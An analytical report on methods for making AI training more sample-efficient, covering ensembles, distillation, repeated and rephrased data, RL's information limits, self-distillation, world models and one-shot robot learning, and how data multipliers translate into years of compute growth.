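An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, can remove most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single new model on the mixture. The new model was one-eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size.

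Distillation helped even when the teacher was a single model no larger than the student. The student did better than its teacher, although the teacher had trained only on the same text. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student in effect combines the teacher's solution with the one it would have found alone. Earlier work had found that models get worse when they train on the output of other models, but keeping the original text in the training data prevented this.

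The largest multiplier that Kim and colleagues report comes from mathematics. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, making several passes over the text and combining eight models in an ensemble. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. An earlier recipe had reached 39.2% with the full 73 billion tokens, and they report that their method needed 17.5 times less data. Part of the improvement came from better settings, as smaller batches and repeated passes raised a single model's score on the same 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. Ensembling added the remaining 4.8 points. Kim and colleagues did not tune the 73-billion-token run in the same way, so a fairer comparison would probably give a smaller multiplier.

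### The Slowrun records

Slowrun shows how far people can push these methods by combining them. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) lists the record entries on 100 million tokens, with the date and running time of each. The table adds a later result from Mandal and colleagues and uses their reference models to convert every loss into a data multiplier, so the multipliers are comparable.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data multiplier |
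|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One large model with strong regularisation | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some of their layers | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | More models and many small changes | 3.001 | 12.1 |
| June | Many copies saved from each training run | 2.987 | 12.9 |

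The March entry that passed 10 was an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total. Q Labs explains that halfway through training, each model began running layers 15 to 24 several times before going on to the last five layers. This gives the model more processing steps per token without adding parameters.

A separate Slowrun track limits each run to one hour on a single machine with eight chips, so it shows what better methods can achieve without much more computation. Between 26 February and 26 April, entrants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in 19 steps, raising the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1. No step lowered the loss by more than 0.03.

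The June result comes from a method called q0, which collects the members of an ensemble from one training run instead of training each from the beginning, as is normal. During the run, the size of the adjustments to the parameters repeatedly rises and falls. When the adjustments are small, the model settles into a good solution and the program saves a copy. Larger adjustments then move the model towards a different solution. Each new copy also learns to match the previous copy's predictions. This helps because the text shows only which token came next, while the previous copy gives a probability for every token that might have. Finally, the program uses a small sample of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the average.

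Mandal and colleagues used q0 to match the tenfold multiplier of an ordinary eight-model ensemble in 56 passes over the text instead of 256. The reduction in computation is closer to threefold, because q0 reuses layers throughout training, while the ordinary ensemble does so only in the second half. Even so, the computation needed to reach a given multiplier can fall quickly once people work on reducing it.

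Returns also diminish. Beyond about three separate training runs, adding another hardly improved q0. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised its multiplier only from 12 to 12.9, a difference of less than 0.02 in the loss. Results on test questions are noisier, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the version with 960 passes scored slightly worse than the version with 256.

Ensembles do little for a developer who makes only one or a few passes over the data. An ensemble of four models trained for one pass each had a loss of 3.687, while one model trained for four passes reached 3.365. Saving four copies of the model near the end of that single run and averaging their outputs lowered the loss to 3.326. This takes almost no extra training compute, but the improvement is small and the developer has to run all four copies.

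### Writing new text from old

A developer can also use a model to rewrite the text. Earlier studies that Qin and colleagues cite found that rephrased web pages made training three to ten times faster. Qin and colleagues compared rephrasing with repeating the original text, using a language model to turn each document into up to 16 new versions, such as questions, tables and mathematics problems. At 20 tokens per parameter, rephrasing clearly beat repetition only for models with up to about 50 million parameters, and repetition was better above about 190 million. The researchers expect rephrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

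As in Edman and Fraser's BabyLM entry, the new versions could contain knowledge that the rewriting model got from other text. Yang and colleagues' (2025) Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining avoids this problem. It finds pairs of related documents in the original text and trains a model to write one document from the other. That model then generates many new documents, and the developer trains a model on these together with the originals. Everything in the new documents comes from the original text, but training on them may teach connections between documents that a model doesn't learn from training on each one separately. Qin and colleagues measured only repetition and paraphrasing, so their results don't show whether this method would also lose its value in larger models.

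### Training on artificial patterns first

Some researchers have tried to give language models a head start like the one evolution may have given people. They use pre-pretraining, which is brief training on artificial patterns before the model sees any language. One kind of pattern is a sequence of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed, meant to teach the model to track the nested structure that sentences also have. Another comes from cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change step by step according to a hidden rule. The model has to infer the rule to predict the next grid.

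Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that training on 164 million tokens from cellular automata improved a language model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, by 5.7%. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, repeated an experiment of this kind and found a similar gain of 5.4%. They then changed the random initial values of the model's parameters. This helped the models trained only on language more than the others, and the advantage disappeared.

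Some benefit remained when the artificial training was added to the ordinary training. With the best starting parameters for each method, brackets and cellular automata both helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of language, about as much as a child hears. They no longer helped at 1 billion tokens.

Stern and colleagues also tested whether the artificial patterns justify the computation they require. They spent 1%, 5% or 10% of a fixed compute budget on pre-pretraining and the rest on language. None of these models had a lower loss on language than one trained only on language with the same budget. This was true even with only 100 million tokens of text, which had to be repeated, and for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

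The models seem to forget what they learn from the patterns once training on language begins. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this, but it did not significantly improve their language either. A better set of patterns might still work, but so far there is no sign that the method can supply what people get from evolution.

### Cost and scale

The best of these methods have data multipliers of roughly 2 to 13, or 17.5 on one set of mathematical text, and they generally need much more computation. The Slowrun record of 23 April used about 350 times as much chip time as the first entry and had a multiplier about three times as high. These results fit Knoche's expectation that most ways of closing the gap will need more total computation than current models use. If computation for pretraining keeps growing fourfold a year, after four years a developer could make 256 passes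 over the text instead of one, but only by using all of that growth for rereading.

It is unclear whether the multipliers would be as large on much more text. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments on up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at almost the same rate with each recipe as the amount of text increased. If that continues, the multiplier would stay about the same at any scale. They describe this analysis as preliminary because it fits curves to the estimated limits of other curves. Qin and colleagues found instead that repeated and rephrased text loses value as models grow.

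Both could be right, because they asked different questions. Kim and colleagues let the model grow without limit while the text stays fixed, whereas Qin and colleagues' most pessimistic figures are for models with an ordinary ratio of parameters to text. Leading developers are much closer to the second case. The largest model that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens had seven parameters per token. At that ratio, a developer with 40 trillion tokens would need a model with 280 trillion parameters, 56 times as many as Patel estimates leading models have, and would then have to train it on the same text several times.

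There is little evidence from larger training runs. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) reports on a model with about 700 million parameters that reuses its layers, a technique also used in the Slowrun records. After 232.8 billion tokens, it matched the loss that a standard model reached after 400 billion, a multiplier of 1.7. Its training text was over 2,000 times as much as Slowrun allows, but still far less than leading developers use.

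The larger multipliers still cost far too much computation to provide the sudden general gain that the forecast requires.

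## Learning new skills from little experience

Getting more out of a fixed amount of text mainly helps pretraining. Developers teach a model most of its working skills afterwards, with expert examples and reinforcement learning. Patel's forecast depends on this later stage because it is about AI learning a job from the small amount of experience the job provides.

### Why reinforcement learning takes so much practice

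RL needs its hundreds or thousands of rollouts per task because each attempt gives the model very little information.

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, writes 10,000 tokens each time, and gets the right answer twice. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular RL method for language models, compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failed ones 0.25 below. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, giving all tokens in an attempt the same weight. If a failed attempt went wrong at token 6,000, training penalizes the 5,999 sensible tokens before it as much as the mistake. It takes many attempts for these errors in assigning credit to average out.

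If all eight attempts fail, as often happens on hard problems, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Even when the model sometimes succeeds, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a success rate of p, each attempt provides at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average.

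| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that all eight attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 99% |

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information a model can gain from reinforcement learning (RL) and from pretraining. He estimates that for most of pretraining a model can gain about 3 bits from each token, or 30,000 bits from 10,000 tokens. In RL, 10,000 tokens of reasoning give at most one bit. When a model practises long tasks as an agent, an attempt can run to a million tokens, so RL offers roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

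### Why a few bits can be enough

RL works very well on language models, though by these figures it should hardly work. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge points out that models often go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. Even ten steps can bring a large gain, although each step uses the scores of many rollouts.

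Millidge thinks RL can work with so few bits because they concern exactly what the developer wants. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it is about which word comes next and has little to do with whether a task succeeds. He points out that a model trained to imitate its own successful attempts token by token gets much more information per attempt than it does with RL, but improves less.

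Ord accepts part of this. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he agrees that knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He suspects that the drawback of RL is that it teaches narrow skills. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but practising one Atari game usually made an agent worse at learning another.

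Millidge also thinks that RL doesn't generalise far and works only when the model is already close to having the skill. For harder tasks, developers first continue pretraining on material that resembles the behaviour they want, until the model succeeds often enough for RL to work. So RL can be quick because the model has already learned from a lot of data, including the expert examples that Patel complains about.

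How hard it is to get all these rollouts depends on the task. In mathematics and programming, computers can produce and check them, which takes computation but little human time. Suitable tasks and expert examples are scarcer. When the practice has to happen in the real world, rollouts are scarce too. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who observes that a model learning to manage month-long projects in this way would get one bit of information a month.

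### Getting more from each attempt

One remedy is partial credit, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a finely graded score. Developers can also train a separate model to score each step of the reasoning, but they then have to make that scorer reliable. Older RL systems used value functions, which predict the final score partway through an attempt, and replay, which lets a system learn again from old attempts. Millidge reports that both work poorly for language models. He suspects that pretraining leaves a model so finely tuned that learning from an older version's attempts disrupts it.

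On-policy self-distillation, which two groups introduced within days of each other in January 2026, makes use of in-context learning. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a version called SDPO:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message. If another attempt succeeded, that solution can serve as feedback.
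3. A copy of the model gets the task and the feedback together. It doesn't write a new answer, but goes through the original attempt and gives a probability for every token that could have come next at each point.
4. Training moves the model's own probabilities, without the feedback, towards the copy's.

In one example, a model must write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its answer includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." A copy of the model with that feedback in its prompt disagrees with the original answer at only a few tokens, around the mistake. Training can then correct those tokens and leave the rest alone.

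This produces many corrections. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field (Robert and Qader, 2026), gives the example of a 1,024-token attempt by a model with a vocabulary of about 150,000. The comparison covers about 150 million probabilities, whereas ordinary RL gives the attempt a single score. But the copy has only the model's existing knowledge and the feedback to draw on, so the corrections are only as good as the model's in-context learning.

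In the first results, Hübotter and colleagues reached 48.8% accuracy on a set of competitive programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Their method needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original programming experiment trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back only some of the checks on each answer. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the problems kept for testing.

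| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The figures are changes in percentage points after 200 training steps. SDPO made the models much better at problems they had practised but worse at others. On the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO even on the practised problems after about 160 steps, whereas the original comparison had stopped at around 80.

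The same thing happened across subjects. Training on chemistry questions with SDPO raised a model's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, while GRPO raised it to 68.9%. But the model's average score on biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points after SDPO, whereas it rose slightly after GRPO. A method that causes such losses in other skills is of little use for learning jobs.

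*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced the other version, which gives the copy a worked solution instead of feedback. It appeared to match GRPO on mathematics with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000. But Adhinarta and colleagues found that the worked solution barely changed the copy's probabilities. Most of the gain came from running the copy in a mode where the model reasons at length before answering, a style the student learned to imitate. The model could already reason this way, so the small number of attempts is weak evidence of how fast it could learn something new.

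Robert and Qader count more than 200 papers that build on these two. They say the main failure is collapse, in which the model tries a narrower and narrower range of approaches to a problem. They also warn that small gains on the usual tests are unreliable. One popular mathematics test has thirty questions, and two runs of the same model can differ by up to 15 points. Some researchers now use self-distillation to supplement the pass-or-fail score. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026), for example, keeps the score and adds the copy's corrections.

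Self-distillation may still be useful on a single hard problem, where the training doesn't need to carry over to other problems. Ordinary RL can't learn until the model has succeeded once, but SDPO can learn from the error messages of failed attempts. Hübotter and colleagues tried it on programming questions that the original model almost never solved in 64 attempts, and it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

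### Practising in a learned simulator

An agent can also need less real experience if it practises in a world model, a learned simulator of its environment. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that a network learns from records of past play to predict the outcome and reward of each action. The agent then practises on these predictions and needs the real environment only to build and improve the simulator.

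The standard test is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, or about two hours of play per game. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), an early system, SimPLe, alternated between collecting 6,400 frames of real play and practising on 16,000 rollouts imagined by its world model. After 100,000 actions, it did 2.1 times as well as a leading method without a world model.

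EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, does far better. Before each move, it tries out a few actions in its world model and searches further along the promising ones. It also re-examines old play with its latest model to learn more from it. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its mean score is 2.43 and its median is 1.29.

The mean is high because the system is far ahead in a few games. In Asterix, for example, it scored about 62,000 and the human player scored 8,500. By Knoche's count, it outscored the human player in 15 of the 26 games. It does worst in games where a player has to explore for a long time to find any reward. In Private Eye, it scored 100 and the human player scored about 70,000.

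The human player in this test also had only about two hours to get used to each game. So in fast games with frequent rewards, a program that starts with no knowledge of the world can already learn from as little play as a person does. The factor of about 100 suggested by the 2018 video game experiment is probably out of date for games like these.

EfficientZero V2 learns each game separately. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a lower score, 1.10, but uses a single model to play all the games, which is closer to what a general learner would have to do.

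Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), applies the idea to Minecraft, a much larger game. It learned a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded play by paid players, then practised only inside that simulator. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in a row. Earlier systems that imitated recorded play had used 100 times as much data and did worse. Even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' mouse and keyboard inputs, Dreamer 4 learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. A developer could therefore build much of a simulator from ordinary video, though 2,500 hours of play is still more than a year of full-time work for one person.

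Office work is harder to simulate. Programming and mathematics have little need for a simulator, because running the real program usually takes little compute and is always accurate. A simulator would help most with work that involves customers, colleagues or slow experiments, but it would have to predict how people and organisations respond. Some developers already use models to play users during training, within narrow limits. Knoche expects world models to close much of the gap, but says nobody has shown one general enough to train a language model across all its domains.

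Sutton and Javed doubt that anyone will build a good enough simulator of the real world. In the Sequoia Capital episode, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations from real experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Dreamer 4 shows that a simulator can be good enough for one large game, but Minecraft's rules don't change, and an agent playing it can't encounter anything the game's designers left out.

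A result from November 2026 is closer to office work. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a world model of a computer terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Induction Labs, which built it, had a model explore the terminal by itself, without human-supervised data in that stage of training. The resulting system beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of terminal use that it had not trained on. Terminals are among the easiest working environments to explore this way because mistakes do no harm and commands return results immediately.

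### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes objects to calling such systems sample efficient. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself and trained on 40 million games. Suppose someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head". Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million total an important fact about how the program learns. A person who becomes good at chess hasn't played millions of games, even in imagination.

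Forethought counts only real-world data because only that data is scarce. A company that wants to automate a job can buy more computation, but it can't easily get ten thousand more examples of a rare engineering fault.

Both positions are sound because they answer different questions. Byrnes is comparing learning algorithms with the brain, and imagined practice shows that the algorithms still need far more repetition than the brain does. For forecasting AI capability, real data matters more, but the computation also has to be practical. It is practical for Atari games, where the Mixture-of-World Models system trained for about 3.5 hours per game on ordinary graphics cards. A simulator of a business would be much larger, and each imagined rollout would take more computation.

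### Learning from a single demonstration

In-context learning is fast, but models acquire the ability through slow pretraining on an enormous amount of data. Language models have had this ability for years, and it appeared in robots in 2026.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that controls robot arms. A person performs a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's memory, which holds the last 30 seconds. The robot then attempts the task with no further training, although nobody designed the model to learn from demonstrations. Across ten tasks, such as unzipping a pouch or taking the lid off a jar, it succeeded 59% of the time.

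With slightly more data, the robot could also learn lasting skills. Training on five minutes of demonstrations per task, about 50 examples, raised its success rate to 83%. This took ten parameter updates, whereas earlier robot models had typically needed tens of thousands. On one task, a single update based on one minute of data gave a 66.5% success rate.

These are among the strongest results for learning new skills from little experience. They don't contradict Patel's point about robots, because he was writing about complex, open-ended work and these tasks are short and simple. The model had also been in pretraining for more than eight months on recordings from homes, warehouses and factories. The ten adjustments changed its parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist AI compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Millidge gives a similar account of RL on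 language models.

Skills learned from one demonstration are also more brittle than trained ones, and they disappear when the recording leaves the model's 30-second memory. The demonstration has to be short enough to fit in that memory. Trained skills last, but Generalist AI adapted the model to each task separately, which doesn't test whether it can keep adding skills without losing earlier ones, as a worker must.

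Other companies report similar progress. NVIDIA, whose computers Skild AI used for the work, says that Skild's S1 model can learn long tasks from one video without changing its parameters. A demonstration may not be enough for delicate work such as fitting a tiny screw, so Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) uses RL. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues train small networks by trial and error on a compact summary of what a large robot model perceives. The robots learned to install screws, fasten zip ties and plug in cables with a few hours of practice, and in some cases minutes. The small networks include a value function, a tool that works badly when developers apply it to a whole language model. Keeping the new learning in a small network may be one way to avoid that problem.

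### Companies founded on sample efficiency

Investors have put a great deal of money into the search for better methods. The largest investment is in Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026, at four times its January valuation. It has no product yet. Some of its work is unrelated to data, such as rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and one founder says that even 10% more performance per chip would be very valuable.

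Stanciuc also mentions AMI Labs, AI pioneer Yann LeCun's company, which raised about $1 billion in March to work on world models. Flourish, run by software engineer Thomas Reardon, was seeking about $500 million in May for AI modelled on the brain, though its stated aim is to save energy. Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab has the most ambitious target, a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Dina reports in *Machenta’s $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data* (2026) that Machenta raised $40 million to teach robots a task from one demonstration.

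These are all plans. The published results come mostly from university groups and from companies such as Generalist AI and Physical Intelligence, which set out to build useful robots and found that this required learning from little data. The funding shows that experienced investors think a large advance is possible, not that anyone has made one. A laboratory with no product to sell would have little reason to publish such an advance early.

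### Results at the scale of leading models

In-context learning is the only one of these methods that already works across many domains in the largest models, but the model doesn't retain what it learns. World models have produced lasting skills from little real experience, but only in settings that a developer can simulate, such as games and driving. Adhinarta and colleagues tested self-distillation on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Patel's estimate for a leading model is about 350 times the size of the largest of these. Larger models might do better, since Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains from SDPO grew with model size. But they measured those gains on the programming test, which used the same problems for training and testing.

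A related method, ordinary on-policy distillation, is already used on large models. A different, more capable model scores the student's attempts. Adhinarta and colleagues note that developers use it to improve small models and to merge several specialists into one, and they cite the team behind Kimi, one of the leading Chinese models. This needs much less practice than RL, but only because another model has already practised the skill. If no model has the skill a developer wants, one must still be trained with the full amount of practice.

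Leading companies may have better methods that they keep secret. They have strong reasons to look for them, and they don't publish how many rollouts or expert examples their models need to learn a new skill. Their spending is the best outside evidence of whether they have found such methods. According to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, suppliers of expert examples and practice tasks were earning billions of dollars a year in June 2026 and growing fast. A company that could teach its models a profession from a handful of examples would have little reason to keep buying so many.

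## What existing compute and stored data would yield

The size of any jump depends on how much more capability developers could get from the compute and data they already have. The scaling law gives a first estimate, because it shows how much extra compute would have the same effect as a given multiplier on data.

### From saved data to saved computation

Suppose a new method learns as much from one token as the old one learns from k tokens, at the same computation per token. In the Chinchilla law, kD then replaces D:

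L = E + A/N^α + B/(kD)^β

1. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A budget of C operations therefore allows any model size and amount of text for which N × D = C/6.
2. Under the new method, the loss depends on N and on the effective data, kD. The same budget allows N × kD = kC/6.
3. A developer using the old method with a budget of kC would have exactly the same choices, so the lowest loss is the same.

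If a method needs no extra computation per token, a data multiplier of k is therefore also a compute multiplier of k. If it needs c times as much computation per token, the budget allows only N × kD = (k/c) × C/6, and the compute multiplier is k/c. With k = 100, the method is equivalent to having five times the compute if c = 20, but only half the compute if c = 200.

Training on repeated text illustrates the formula. Under the law that Qin and colleagues fitted, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, four passes are worth about 3.1 times the original text. They take four times the computation, so k/c is 0.78. Sixteen passes are worth 4.9 times the original text, which lowers k/c to 0.31. Repetition can't raise k/c above 1, because a repeated token never counts for more than a fresh one in this law.

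The equivalence also assumes that the developer uses the saved computation to train a larger model. When α and β are about equal, the best use of a multiplier of 100 is to train a model ten times as large on a tenth as many tokens. Generating each token then takes ten times the computation, so the same computers can generate only about a tenth as many. Distillation could shrink the model, with some loss of quality.

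If the developer keeps the model at its present size, even an infinite k removes only the data term of the scaling law. In a compute-optimal model, that term is about half of the loss above E. With the exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.35 and 0.37, the largest possible gain is equivalent to using about 40 times as much compute.

### When data run short

The requirement that k exceed c applies only while the developer can still get fresh data. Once the data run out, the old method can't get below a loss of E + B/D^β, however large the model, but the new method can approach E + B/(kD)^β. A developer with enough computation can therefore benefit from the new method even if it uses more computation than it saves.

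Suppose k = 10, c = 20 and both exponents are 0.35. A developer with just enough computation to train a compute-optimal model on all its text does better with the old method, because switching to the new one would have the same effect as halving its computation. If the old method can use extra computation only to train a larger model, the two methods do equally well at about 18 times the original amount. At 100 times the original amount, the new method's avoidable loss is 16% lower.

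### How many years of progress

The size of a discontinuity, in years of compute growth, is the logarithm of the compute multiplier divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

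| Yearly growth | Tenfold multiplier | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (training compute, best estimate) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 times (low end of the range) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 6 times (high end of the range) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.5 times (computing power of AI chips sold each quarter) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
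| 20 times (training compute and better methods together) | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

If growth slows, the same multiplier will equal more years of growth. Part of the fivefold growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months. The largest developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Once they hold much of the supply, their growth will depend more on chip production, according to Epoch AI, so the table includes the slower rate.

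The bottom row comes closest to the definition of a discontinuity, which counts all progress at the old rate. It combines growth in computation with Amodei's guess that training to a given level gets four times cheaper every year, although the two overlap a little because cheaper chips contribute to both. On this combined trend, a tenfold multiplier equals about nine months of progress, and a thousandfold multiplier equals a little over two years. A ten-year jump would require a multiplier of about ten trillion.

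Something like a tenfold gain from existing compute has happened once already. Around September 2024, researchers found RL techniques that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by roughly ten times. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new training does as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. The estimate is rough and varies with the test.

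OpenAI couldn't immediately apply the new training techniques at full scale. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI made GPT-5 a smaller model because it didn't have time to run the experiments and produce the training data needed to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. So a developer with a large cluster may not get the full gain from a new method in its first training run.

### Rare skills and the average loss

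Measuring a gain in sample efficiency in years of scaling may understate its effect, because that measure is based on the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. A skill that appears in one document in a million hardly affects the loss. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, a method that lowers the minimum could let it learn many rare skills at once while barely changing the loss.

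Nobody has measured how data is distributed across skills, so any figure for this effect is only an illustration. Suppose the number of skills with at least x examples is proportional to x^−s. If a model needs k times fewer examples to learn each skill, the number of skills it can learn rises by a factor of k^s. With s = 0.5, a model that needs 100 times less data can learn ten times as many skills, but this result depends heavily on s.

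| Exponent s | 10 times less data | 100 times less data | 1,000 times less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times the skills | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

If the web is the only source of training data for a skill, developers without a breakthrough in sample efficiency would have to wait for the web to grow. At the 3% yearly growth in web text that Kim and colleagues cite, getting 100 times as much text would take about 156 years. A breakthrough would save much less time where developers can pay experts to write more examples.

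Ten times as many skills may not be worth ten times as much, because the newly learnable ones are rarer and many may matter little. Suppose each skill's value is proportional to its number of examples, and the most common skill has a million times the minimum currently needed to learn it. If s is 0.5, making ten times as many skills learnable would add less than 0.1% to their total value.

On the other hand, a job usually combines many skills, and an employer can hand it to an AI only when the AI has nearly all of them. If a job takes 20 skills and a model has a 90% chance of having each one, it has all 20 only 12% of the time. At 99%, it has them all 82% of the time. Patel's example of the biologist who makes a hundred small judgments in a working day suggests that rare skills matter a great deal to whether an AI can take over a job.

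The experimental evidence is mixed. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on standard tests whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. But the models had at most 600 million parameters, and the researchers averaged scores over tests of common abilities such as reading comprehension. The BabyLM results fit the idea of a minimum better, since models trained on 100 million words did well on grammar but scored close to chance on everyday world knowledge.

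### What developers already hold

At the end of 2025, five leading developers were using computing power equivalent to about 6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million, 17 times as much as two years earlier. Roughly half went to serving customers and half to research and development. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing power for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If that was also true in 2025, less than a quarter of its total computing power went to training the models it released. It could have moved more to a single promising run, but only by cutting back its other research or its service to customers.

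The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, it could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 6 trillion parameters on 125 trillion tokens of text, about three times the 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout.

If each token were as useful for training as 100 tokens are now, without requiring more compute to process, the best model for the same training compute would have about 62 trillion parameters and need only 12.5 trillion tokens. Developers already have that much text, so they could use the full gain in efficiency. Running such a large model for customers would be harder than finding enough text to train it.

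RL has also produced an enormous number of recorded attempts at tasks. Current methods get little from these records once the model has changed, because replay (training on old attempts) works poorly for language models. A method that could learn from old attempts would make the records valuable. Records of customer use could add to them where customers allow it.

Developers have also bought expert demonstrations. Forethought mentions a reported OpenAI project that paid former investment bankers to build financial models, and the company Mechanize, which turns real software systems into practice tasks for RL. These collections are expensive for their size, so a method that got ten times as much from each example would save a lot of money.

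But stored data don't cover every job. Forethought distinguishes a general shortage of data from a lack of coverage, where the data leave out a skill entirely. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst built one. Better sample efficiency reduces the number of examples a model needs, but somebody still has to record the first few. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. For jobs like these, the gain would come only after months of new recording.

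### Is data or computation scarcer now?

Qin and colleagues call a training run compute-bound when more computation on the same text still lowers the loss, data-bound when only new text does, and model-bound when only a larger model does. In their fitted law, the compute-bound range narrows as models grow, which suggests that leading developers will increasingly run short of text.

Data had begun to limit some AI developers by 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among that model's developers, quotes one of them as saying that OpenAI was mostly short of compute through GPT-4, but was "much more data bound" in some respects starting with GPT-4.5. In September 2026, Forethought judged that limits on the quantity and quality of data were already somewhat reducing the benefit of larger pretraining runs.

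Compute was scarce at the same time. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that companies lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers. Many also lacked enough in one place for a very large training run. Companies are still buying compute as fast as they can. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Some of that spending goes to meeting customer demand, so it doesn't show that training is short of compute, but the same machines can also be used for training.

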